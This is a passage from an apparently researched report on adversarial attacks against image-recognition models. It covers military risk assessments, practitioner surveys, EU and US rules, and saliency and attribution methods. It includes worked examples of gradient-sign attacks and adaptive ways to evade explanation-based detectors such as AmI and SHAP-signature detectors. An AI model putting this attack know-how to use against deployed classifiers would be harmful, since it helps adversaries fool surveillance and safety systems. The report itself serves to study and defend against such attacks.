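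Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about what follows from the test set attack. He thought that a security test should also consider how easily an attacker can find an error, whether it recurs every time and whether other models share it. A rare error with those properties may matter more than many scattered ones. He therefore suggested choosing a model according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. Suppose that a share q of the inputs comes from an attacker. If c₀ and r₀ are the ordinary model's clean and robust accuracy, and c₁ and r₁ are the robust model's, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

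q(r₁ − r₀) > (1 − q)(c₀ − c₁).

Under attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets nothing right and the robust one gets 73.71% right. The robust model is the better choice if q, the share of inputs that attackers supply, exceeds about 7%. A comparison of other models that the paper reproduces gave a similar threshold, 7.1%. The threshold is lower if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary errors, and falls to 0.8% if they do ten times as much. These thresholds apply only to attackers who stay within the tested budget, which the lines across the digits exceeded.

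### The case for concern

Yu and Chopra, the US Army engineers who photographed scale models of military vehicles, expect automated analysis to become part of military decisions. They argue that users must understand how a model produces its outputs and how sensitive it is to perturbations. They borrow the psychological term "theory of mind", the ability to understand what someone else is thinking, and regard something like it as a condition for trusting a model with life-or-death decisions.

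This argument holds regardless of how often attacks succeed. Soldiers know roughly when binoculars will stop being useful, because fog and distance affect their own eyes too, but a model may fail after a change that its user would not notice or think important. A commander who has no measurements of a model's sensitivity has no good reason to rely on it, even if it is robust. The argument supports testing, but it cannot show how large the danger is.

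David Danks, then head of the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2020 essay for IEEE Spectrum that adversarial attacks could make military confrontations less stable, because people find it hard to predict when an attack will occur or how the system will respond. He thinks that in war someone will almost certainly go to the trouble of computing a perturbation, even if one might hope that nobody would in everyday life. Armies most want to send machines instead of soldiers into areas the enemy controls, where the enemy has the time and ability to prepare the surroundings.

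He proposes keeping people involved, since a person can see at once that a turtle is not a rifle. He concedes that this fails for much of surveillance, because sensors around the world collect more data than people could ever look at, so software filters what they see. Some sensors pass on only the readings that their own software flags as unusual. The original image that would have exposed an attack may no longer exist, or there may be no time to look at it.

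Danks's extreme example is nuclear weapons. Even if a state lets only people decide whether to launch, they may base that decision on a picture of the world assembled by software. He accepts that intelligence services have always faced deception, but points out that no ordinary trick would make a human officer mistake a turtle for a rifle. An adviser who knows the usual kinds of deception might therefore not think to check whether the software had been fooled in this way.

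Danks cites laboratory demonstrations, including the turtle and the stop sign with tape on it, to support the claim that such attacks are feasible. These demonstrations show that the errors are possible, but not that an opponent could cause them on demand in a system it has never seen. In an analysis for NATO, Alhajjar repeats much of Danks's reasoning and cites him for it, so the analysis adds examples but little independent support.

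### The case that the risk is smaller

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. Their main reasons are that an opponent would need a lot of knowledge and a practical way to get the altered input to the sensor, and that cheaper methods without computed perturbations often work better. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the original papers showed only the best examples.

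Their trials support the point about delivery better than the point about knowledge. In the digital test, attackers without access to the target did almost as well as attackers with full knowledge of it. In the desert, the patches failed to hide the Jeep even though the attackers knew everything about the detectors.

Gilmer and colleagues, whom RAND's researchers cite, had criticised the research itself four years earlier. They examined more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowed only a small change to it. They found no convincing real case in which an attacker had to follow those rules. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer can write a message from scratch. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works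 at every distance and in any light.

A small perturbation is a poor choice even for an attacker who must get past both a camera and a human guard, and so has more reason to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues consider a face recognition system at a checkpoint and conclude that an intruder would prefer a good mask, which might also fool the guard, to spectacle frames with a computed pattern that fools only the software.

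If real attackers have more freedom than the papers assume, a model that passes the standard test may be less secure than its score suggests. Gilmer and colleagues therefore want researchers to start from an actual system and ask what an attacker could do to it. Similarly, RAND's first recommendation is that the department assess, for each system, whether an opponent wants to interfere with it, what the opponent could plausibly do and at what cost, and what a remedy would cost.

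RAND also recommends protecting model weights and training data, keeping track of new attacks and reproducing them, and combining several image sizes and kinds of sensor. To limit the damage from stolen weights, it tested dividing the training data among several models and keeping spares to replace a stolen one. Three models each trained on a third of the data kept only 10% to 12% accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

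The remaining recommendation concerns how quickly defenders notice and counter an attack. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and benefited from noticing quickly when its own stopped working. They estimate that it would take days to weeks to develop a countermeasure for a model, hours to install it, and weeks to train people to work differently. They cannot estimate how long it would take to notice the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often people check.

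Spot checks can take days to reveal an attack. Suppose analysts re-examine 1% of the images in which the software found nothing, and an attack hides a target in 20 images a day. The analysts then have an 18% chance of seeing one of these images on any given day, and the average wait is five and a half days. Zhang and colleagues say that an attack can work only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining against a known example is easy. But that one attack could hide targets for a week before analysts discover it, and developing the remedy could then take days or weeks.

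### Where they part

Danks and RAND assess partly different threats. RAND studied whether an opponent could hide an object from airborne sensors by physical means, and left out decoys and intrusions into the defender's network. Danks worries about anything that distorts what commanders believe, including decoys and network intrusions.

RAND and Danks make different assumptions about human review. In RAND's scenario, people confirm each detection, which catches false alarms but not missed targets, so RAND relies on other sensors to find those. Danks assumes that in many surveillance systems, the software's conclusions reach commanders without human review.

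More trials are least likely to resolve the disagreement about rare events. RAND asks whether an attack would be practical and cheaper than the alternatives. That test suits a weapon that an opponent would have to use repeatedly, but in a nuclear crisis, one well-timed error might be enough. A low success rate in trials would therefore reassure a commander who has to find trucks every day much more than one who has to judge a single warning of an attack.

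Another key open question is how much private testing helps an attacker, and evidence could settle it. An opponent who has captured a drone can run the search described above and test painted patterns under real lighting, rather than assume that a computed pattern will still work when filmed. In the desert trial, RAND gave its attackers full knowledge of the detectors but did not let them keep adjusting the patches outdoors until one worked.

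### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build and run machine-learning systems show how often those systems are open to attack and whether anyone has noticed an attack. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models, detect attacks and respond to them.

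In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 17.3% had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system, but only three described evasion. One wrote about job applicants who sent many applications to find out what worked. The other two described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

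Three may be an undercount. One respondent, asked about a different attack, described users who tested comments to see which ones triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned. This is a query attack done by hand, and it closely resembles the search calculation. Many other descriptions were too vague to classify, and respondents could not report attacks they hadn't noticed.

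Respondents who thought evasion irrelevant to their work most often said that an attacker could not reach the model's inputs (11 replies) or that their application ruled it out (10). Seven doubted that anyone would have a motive, which an army can hardly assume about its adversaries.

In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their systems. Outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, in 4.1% of cases. When access to the model itself was not required, the figure rose to 34.6%. The table compares the number of queries practitioners allow with the number assumed in 22 research papers on black-box evasion.

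| Queries allowed | Practitioners | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 11 |

The remaining 19.1% of practitioners did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. This is fair for attacks that estimate gradients from thousands of queries, but a limit of 99 queries gives little protection against someone looking for ordinary mistakes. If the model fails on 1% of candidate inputs, someone who makes 99 independent attempts will find at least one failure 63% of the time.

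Both surveys recruited volunteers, largely through personal contacts and online communities, and the largest groups worked in healthcare and cybersecurity. Their figures don't represent armed forces well, whose opponents may capture equipment that outsiders were not supposed to query.

The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It questioned 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The sample is small, and the results for security (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons made. The 2022 survey gives better support for a similar pattern, since respondents who already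 knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks, but neither result shows whether the concern is justified.

### Guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in 2025 as voluntary guidance (AI 100-2 E2025). It defines the kinds of attack and describes defences and their limits, but does not set a minimum robust accuracy for products. Buyers can use it to write a contract or a test plan, but they still have to choose which attacks and sizes of input change matter for their system.

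US defence policy puts more weight on realistic opponents. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems (3000.09) requires testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. This requirement is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for, and a score on a standard set of photographs would not meet it. DARPA, the department's research agency, has a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team that attacks the military's own AI-equipped systems as an enemy would.

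The European Union legally requires some civilian AI systems to resist evasion. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider that lets anyone query its model may have to do more than a provider that allows no outside access. Grosse and colleagues therefore consider their findings on access relevant to the Act.

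These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain law enforcement systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

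The Act also excludes systems that companies supply or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same detector to an army and a border police force may therefore have to meet Article 15 only for the police version. The army has to write any requirement to withstand evasion into its contract and test for it.

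## Using explanation methods to reveal sensitivity

Yu and Chopra want soldiers to know how sensitive a model is before they rely on it, which its average accuracy does not show. An attribution method gives more specific information by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to one output. For an image, the scores can form a saliency map, a second image in which the most important pixels are the brightest. Some methods measure importance by how the output would respond to a tiny change, which is what an attacker exploits. Others measure it by how different the output would be if part of the input were missing.

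### How the methods work

Gradient saliency scores each input value xᵢ by |∂S/∂xᵢ|, the size of its entry in the input gradient, where S is the score of the chosen class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it as one of the first attribution methods for deep networks. One backward pass through the network produces the whole saliency map.

Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x̄, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance that each value has moved:

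Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the path).

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that these attribution scores always add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

Gradient saliency and integrated gradients can disagree about whether an input value matters. Suppose a class score rises one for one with an input value until that value reaches 1, then stays flat. At a value of 2, the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency is zero. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives 2 × ½ = 1, because the slope is 1 along half of the path from 0 to 2. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) counts the zero as a fault of gradient saliency, since the input value contributed to the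 score. But zero is the right measure of sensitivity to small changes, because an attacker would have to lower the value by more than 1 before the score changed.

Occlusion covers one part of the image with a grey patch, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, so it needs no gradient. Ancona and colleagues warn that this can take hours for a single image and that the result depends heavily on the size of the patch. In their example, the method picked out the main subject of a photograph only when the patches were large.

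LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) hide many combinations of an image's parts. LIME fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores and gives more weight to combinations that resemble the original image. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages each part's effect over every possible order in which the parts could be added one at a time.

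Suppose a classifier's score for "car" is 0.1 with the wheels and windows hidden, 0.3 with only the wheels visible, 0.2 with only the windows visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Adding the wheels first raises the score by 0.2, and adding them second raises it by 0.7, so their SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The windows get 0.35, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.8. Occlusion gives 0.7 for the wheels and 0.6 for the windows, which add up to more than the total because the method counts their joint effect twice. LIME's value for the wheels lies between 0.45 and 0.7, depending on how heavily it weights combinations close to the original image. With 20 parts there are over a million combinations, so in practice SHAP and LIME use a sample or an approximation.

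Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the feature maps inside a convolutional network, small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a feature map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, then calculates

max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

at each position. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) calls the result a coarse attribution. A typical last grid of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has one score for every 1,024 pixels. Although Grad-CAM uses gradients, they describe how the class score responds to the network's internal patterns. The map can show roughly where the evidence for "car" lies, but not which pixels an attacker should change.

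### Slopes and contributions

Of these methods, only gradient saliency directly measures sensitivity to small changes. Ancona and colleagues call it a local method and call integrated gradients and occlusion global. They illustrate the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow to C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. Local attribution gives the slopes, 1.05 and 10, which show that an extra dollar should go into the second investment. Global attribution gives each investment's contribution to the final capital. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000 (the paper prints 1,000 by mistake). An attacker, like the investor with an extra dollar, needs to know which small change will affect the output most. Ancona and colleagues give adversarial perturbations as a practical use of local attribution.

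A single map cannot serve both purposes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this for a weak version of each requirement. The argument starts from the fact that even a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), so a map with D scores cannot represent them all.

### The derivatives an attacker uses

Gradient saliency and the fast gradient sign method both use derivatives with respect to the input. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the right class's lead over the other, multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. The attack uses only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient, while the saliency map shows only the absolute value of each entry in the lead's gradient. To a first approximation, the attack reduces the lead by ε times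 the sum of these absolute values, which is the total brightness of the map before rescaling.

Suppose that a model has four input values, that the leading class is ahead by 0.05, and that the gradient of this lead is (0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1). With a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and fourth values by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The lead falls by

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.08,

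which is more than 0.05, so the label changes.

Software commonly divides a saliency map by its largest value before displaying it. The map for this input then has brightnesses of 1, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. A second model with the gradient (0.05, −0.02, 0, 0.01) produces the same picture, but the same attack lowers its lead by only 0.008, and the label stays the same. To change the label, the attacker would need a budget of 0.625, compared with 0.0625 for the first model. To judge the danger, a user therefore needs the lead and the sum of the unscaled gradient sizes as well as the picture.

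*The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, 2026) studies the derivatives of a network that removes noise from images, and rescales each plot so that the largest absolute value appears as pure black or white. This rescaling is easy to overlook. The paper also relates saliency maps to attacks through the Jacobian, a table of all of a classifier's derivatives with a row for each class and a column for each input value. A saliency map displays one row, while a column shows how one pixel affects every class. The paper describes the column as the attacker's perspective, but the fast gradient sign method also works from rows, which it combines.

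The choice of row matters because a saliency map for one class can miss pixels that an attack uses. In the toy classifier with four pixels, the fourth pixel has a weight of zero for "dog", so it is black in the saliency map for that class. Yet raising it helped the attack turn "dog" into "cat", because its weight for "cat" is 2. A map of the difference between the two scores would have shown the pixel's effect.

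Gradient masking affects saliency maps too. If a defence rounds the colour values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the map is blank, so a user might wrongly conclude that no small change matters.

### What a model relies on

In *Why the Failure?* (2018), written with military coalitions in mind, Tomsett and colleagues argue that interpretability and adversarial attacks are parts of the same problem. Commanders need to know why a model gave an answer so they can justify their decisions, while an opponent wants to know what would change that answer. The researchers use published examples and their own experiments to illustrate how knowledge about one question can help with the other.

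The worked example above is simple because the attack and the map come from the same four numbers. Explanation methods also help attackers. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) cites work by Rosenberg and colleagues, who used these methods to find the features that mattered most to a malware classifier and changed those first.

An explanation can also reveal a weakness that an attacker can exploit without gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. LIME highlighted the snow, so anyone who saw the explanation could guess that the classifier would label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

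A developer could use the same approach to check De Cubber's suggestion that a detector of Russian trucks might rely on dark green paint or the letter "Z". Covering the "Z" in test photographs and measuring the drop in confidence score would show how much the detector depends on it. Digitally repainting the trucks would test its dependence on colour in the same way. These are large changes, so the relevant methods are occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

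Covering one small part at a time may miss evidence spread over a wide area. Ancona and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For one image, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but occlusion of single pixels did not. When they removed pixels in the order each method ranked them, the pixels chosen by occlusion had more effect on the output at first, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by integrated gradients had more. The empty centre is a plausible clue that the digit is a zero, but no single pixel in it matters much while the others remain. An attacker who changes thousands of pixels at once can exploit this kind of evidence, which a test of one pixel at a time would not reveal.

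### Locating a patch

An adversarial patch has to dominate the model's decision from a small area, so an attribution method has a good chance of finding it. *SentiNet* (2018) first extracts the regions that most influence the prediction. Ordinary photographs have such regions too, so the method then pastes the extracted regions onto harmless test images. If a pasted region takes over the prediction in a way that ordinary regions do not, SentiNet treats the original image as an attack. This check does not require knowing how the attacker made the patch. It is less suited to a faint perturbation spread over the whole image, which has no small region to cut out.

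*SpaNN* (2025) looks for patches in one of the network's early layers. It marks the internal units whose importance exceeds a threshold, repeats this for a series of thresholds, and analyses how the clustering of the marked units changes. The paper reports a detection accuracy of at least 86.13% for object detectors and 96.64% for image classifiers, regardless of the number of patches.

These defences depend on the patch standing out, and attackers can check whether it does. *IAP* (2025), which describes a method for making patches that people do not notice, measures how often the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map lies outside the patch. In those cases, a defender who examined only that point would miss the patch.

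*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) can certify, with 99% confidence, that an explanation will include altered words among those it reports as important. It works with a classifier that takes a vote over many copies of a text, by default 10,000, each with 80% of the words removed. If an attacker has altered three words in a long text, about half of the copies (0.8³) contain none of them. This limits the attacker's influence on the vote and makes the certification possible. The certified detection rate rises when the explanation reports more words and falls when the attacker may alter more. The researchers also apply the method to images with adversarial patches. Computing the explanation adds less than half a second, but the defender still has to classify the 10,000 copies.

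### Detecting altered inputs

A perturbation spread over the whole image may still leave traces in an explanation of the model's output. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) build on Ilyas and colleagues' idea that an attack changes fragile features and leaves robust ones mostly intact. The model's classification of an altered car image should then rest on an unusual mixture of features. In one example, the explanation for a car image altered so that the model classified it as a cat still showed two of the five bands typical of cars, along with part of a pattern typical of cats. The researchers call their interpretation speculative.

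The detector built by Fidel and colleagues uses SHAP values for the units in a late layer instead of for pixels. For a CIFAR-10 network with 64 such units and ten classes, each image has a "signature" of 640 numbers. They trained a second network on the signatures of 19,463 ordinary images and 10,134 adversarial examples. On new CIFAR-10 images, the detector reached an AUC of 0.966, which means it gives a random adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary image 96.6% of the time. For handwritten digits, the AUC was 0.967. When the researchers left each type of attack out of the training data and tested the detector on that type, the AUC was 0.965 for CIFAR-10 and 0.973 for digits.

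The detector caught most attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, which may be too high for a surveillance system. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that caught every attack at that rate would raise about 50 false alarms for each attack. All the adversarial examples were targeted, so the results do not cover attacks that aim for any wrong label.

The attacks in these tests were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. Fidel and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work and say they are difficult because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable. This may not be much of an obstacle. If the SHAP values explain the raw class scores, which the last layer calculates as weighted sums, then each unit's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation, which an attacker can easily differentiate. Otherwise,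 the attacker could use an approximate gradient, as researchers did to break defences that masked their gradients.

A newer detector gave similar results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested its method on a CIFAR-10 network with four standard attacks:

| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square Attack | 0.888 |
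| Fast gradient sign method | 0.880 |

The detector caught the stronger white-box attacks more easily than the one-step attack, possibly because they push an input far into the wrong class and leave clearer traces. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection could stop earlier. None of the four attacks was designed to evade the detector.

The history of AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability") is a reason for caution. Its developers presented this detector for face recognition models at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes how AmI finds the internal units associated with features that people understand, such as eyes, noses and mouths. AmI then makes a copy of the network in which these units are strengthened and the rest are weakened. If the copy and the original identify a face differently, AmI rejects the image,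 because the original must have relied on something other than recognisable features.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Its detection rate fell to 0% for untargeted attacks, even when the attack took no account of the defence. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and still works against Carlini's attack with different ones. But the defender chose those settings after seeing the attack, and in actual use the attacker can respond to them.

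### Why robust models have sparser maps

Saliency maps of ordinary networks are usually noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the image. Adversarial training makes them sparser, with most pixels dark and the bright ones more often along the outlines of objects. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the norm that limits the attack.

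As in the worked example, the damage from an L-infinity attack depends on the L1 norm of the gradient g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Training against such an attack therefore favours networks for which this norm is small. A penalty on a sum of absolute values tends to make many entries exactly zero. Suppose that raising a weight from zero would reduce the ordinary loss by 0.2 per unit but increase the penalty by 0.3 per unit. Training would then leave the weight at zero. A penalty on the square of the weight would increase very little near zero, so training would give the weight a small nonzero value.

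Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the number of units grow and the budget shrinks towards zero, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest combination of average gradient sum and complexity among those that are as accurate as possible. The proof requires weight decay to shrink at the same rate as the budget, and it covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual method only for particular loss functions. The theorem does not strictly apply to deployed networks, because they have many layers and developers train them with fixed budgets such as 8/255.

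The researchers therefore also tested deep networks. They trained ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 with several adversarial training budgets, five times each, and examined existing ResNet50 models for ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training reduced the gradient sum and increased the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. Even a small budget had these effects while keeping clean accuracy close to that of an ordinary model.

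The share of entries below a threshold can be misleading. With a threshold of 0.06, one of the four entries in the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1) is below it. All four entries of the gradient one tenth as large are below it, although both gradients have the same pattern. Lunk and colleagues also used Hoyer sparsity, which avoids this problem because it compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm:

(√n − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√n − 1).

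The sparsity measure is 0 when all n entries of a gradient have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. It is about 0.54 for both gradients in the example. The measure also rose with the training budget, so the gradients became sparser as well as smaller. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training with an L2 budget increased it, which supports the explanation based on the L-infinity norm.

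A sparse gradient can be a disadvantage against some attackers. For example, the gradients (0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) both have absolute values that add up to 0.8, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget can do equal damage to either model. An attacker with an L1 budget can use all of it on the most sensitive value. With a budget of 0.1, this lowers the lead by 0.05 in the sparse case but only 0.02 in the even one. This may partly explain why the most robust ImageNet model did much worse under L1 attacks than under L-infinity ones.

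Someone who disguises malware also wants to make few changes, because each one might break the program. For this kind of attack, a detector that relies on many features equally should be harder to fool than one that relies on a few. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* measures how evenly explanations spread their scores over the features and compares this with how well the detectors catch malware. Anyone who wants to judge robustness from how the scores are spread therefore has to know what the attacker can change.

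### The most sensitive directions

A saliency map scores pixels one at a time for one class, while an attacker changes many pixels together and may not care which wrong class results. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, calculate which combined change would alter the model's probabilities most. If p_c is the probability of class c and g_c is the gradient of its logarithm, the Fisher information matrix is

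F = p₁g₁g₁ᵀ + p₂g₂g₂ᵀ + … ,

with one term for each class. For a small perturbation d, the difference between the old and new probabilities, measured by a standard quantity called the KL divergence, is approximately ½dᵀFd. With an L2 budget of ε, it can be at most about ½λ₁ε², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. The corresponding eigenvector is the direction in which the attacker should move.

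For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, which is too many to compute with directly. Sengupta and Anastasio instead compute one gradient per class and get the same eigenvalues from a matrix with one row and one column per class, so a task with three classes needs only a 3 by 3 matrix.

The eigenvalue λ₁ gives the magnitude that a rescaled map lacks. With two classes, λ₁ = p₁p₂‖∇s‖₂², where s is the lead of one class over the other. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1) and a lead of 0.05, λ₁ is about 0.075. For the gradient one tenth as large, λ₁ is one hundredth of that value.

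However, a larger eigenvalue does not always mean that an input is easier to attack. Suppose a second input has a lead of 5, compared with 0.05 for the original, and a gradient ten times as large. Its eigenvalue is about 0.20, well above the original's 0.075. But if the lead keeps falling at the same rate, an attacker needs an L2 change of 0.91 to flip the second input's label, compared with 0.09 for the original. The eigenvalue measures how quickly the probabilities change near the image, so the user still needs the lead to estimate the distance to the boundary. Sengupta and Anastasio describe their method as strictly local.

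They also produce a picture by splitting each image into a part along the most sensitive directions and a remainder. With two classes, the only such direction is the gradient of the lead. The sensitive part is therefore the ordinary gradient map multiplied by a single number, which depends on both the image and the gradient. The picture adds information only when there are three or more classes.

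The researchers tested the method on retinal scans, chest X-rays and simulated brain scans. For each explanation method, they replaced the highest-ranked 1%, 2% or 3% of pixels with random noise, did the same for the lowest-ranked pixels, and compared how much the classifier's performance fell. Their method separated the two groups of pixels better than six other methods, including Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP. They did not test plain gradient saliency, an older and simpler method. For the X-rays and brain scans, which have two classes, gradient saliency would have ranked the most sensitive pixels identically, so the comparison does not show an advantage over it.

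The maps did reveal a difference between two networks that detected enlarged hearts in X-rays with similar accuracy. One was most sensitive near the borders of the heart, and the other's sensitivity was spread more widely. Sengupta and Anastasio caution that this does not prove that either network uses more appropriate evidence.

In a final test, they altered the images with the fast gradient sign method and compared the maps before and after. For the retinal scans and X-rays, the correlation between the two maps was almost zero, lower than for any competing method. This sensitivity could help expose an attack, but only if the defender had a clean image of the same scene whose map could be compared with that of the altered image.

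## Tests of whether explanations can be trusted

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that people cannot judge an explanation just by looking at it. Part of their evidence is that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture and uses no trained model, can produce output that looks very much like a saliency map. A map that outlines a bird may look right because the picture contains a bird, whatever the model has learned.

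### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. One replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the saliency map after each step. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change. The other trains a new model on the same images with shuffled labels. Such a model can memorise the labels of more than 95% of its training images, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Its maps should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

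The researchers ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Some of the methods they tested are related to those in the previous section. Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding pixel. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

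| Method | Effect of random weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, outline stays | Mixed |

The results are mixed because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, and the trained model's gradient is (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2). Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 0.45, −0.2). With a random gradient of (−0.6, 0.1, −0.4, 0.7), it gives (0, 0, −0.36, 0.7). Both maps highlight the last two pixels, because a black pixel scores zero whatever the gradient is. A user who sees only the sizes of the scores could mistake the second map for an explanation of a working model.

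Convolutional networks can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random.

Gradient saliency also passes the test with shuffled labels. The tests can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing both does not show that a map highlights the right pixels. A method that displayed the gradient's entries in scrambled order would also react to new weights. Results for one kind of model may not hold for another, so researchers have extended the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports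 that its own maps for a vision transformer changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

### Changing the map but not the label

Even a method that passes can give very different maps for two nearly identical images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such pairs with an attack that solves

max over ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε of D(I(x), I(x + d)), with f(x + d) = f(x).

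I is the saliency map and D measures how much it changes. The condition on the right keeps the model's label the same. The researchers attacked gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity with its activity for a reference image. On 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, their attacks changed the maps without changing any label, and the model's confidence changed little. In one example with a budget of 8 levels, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

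Random noise also changed the maps. When the researchers randomly moved every value in the image up or down by 8 levels, the maps before and after shared on average fewer than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%. However, the noise did not much change the overall shape of the maps, so the low overlap exaggerates the change a viewer would notice.

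Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map they wanted. They looked for a change d that minimises
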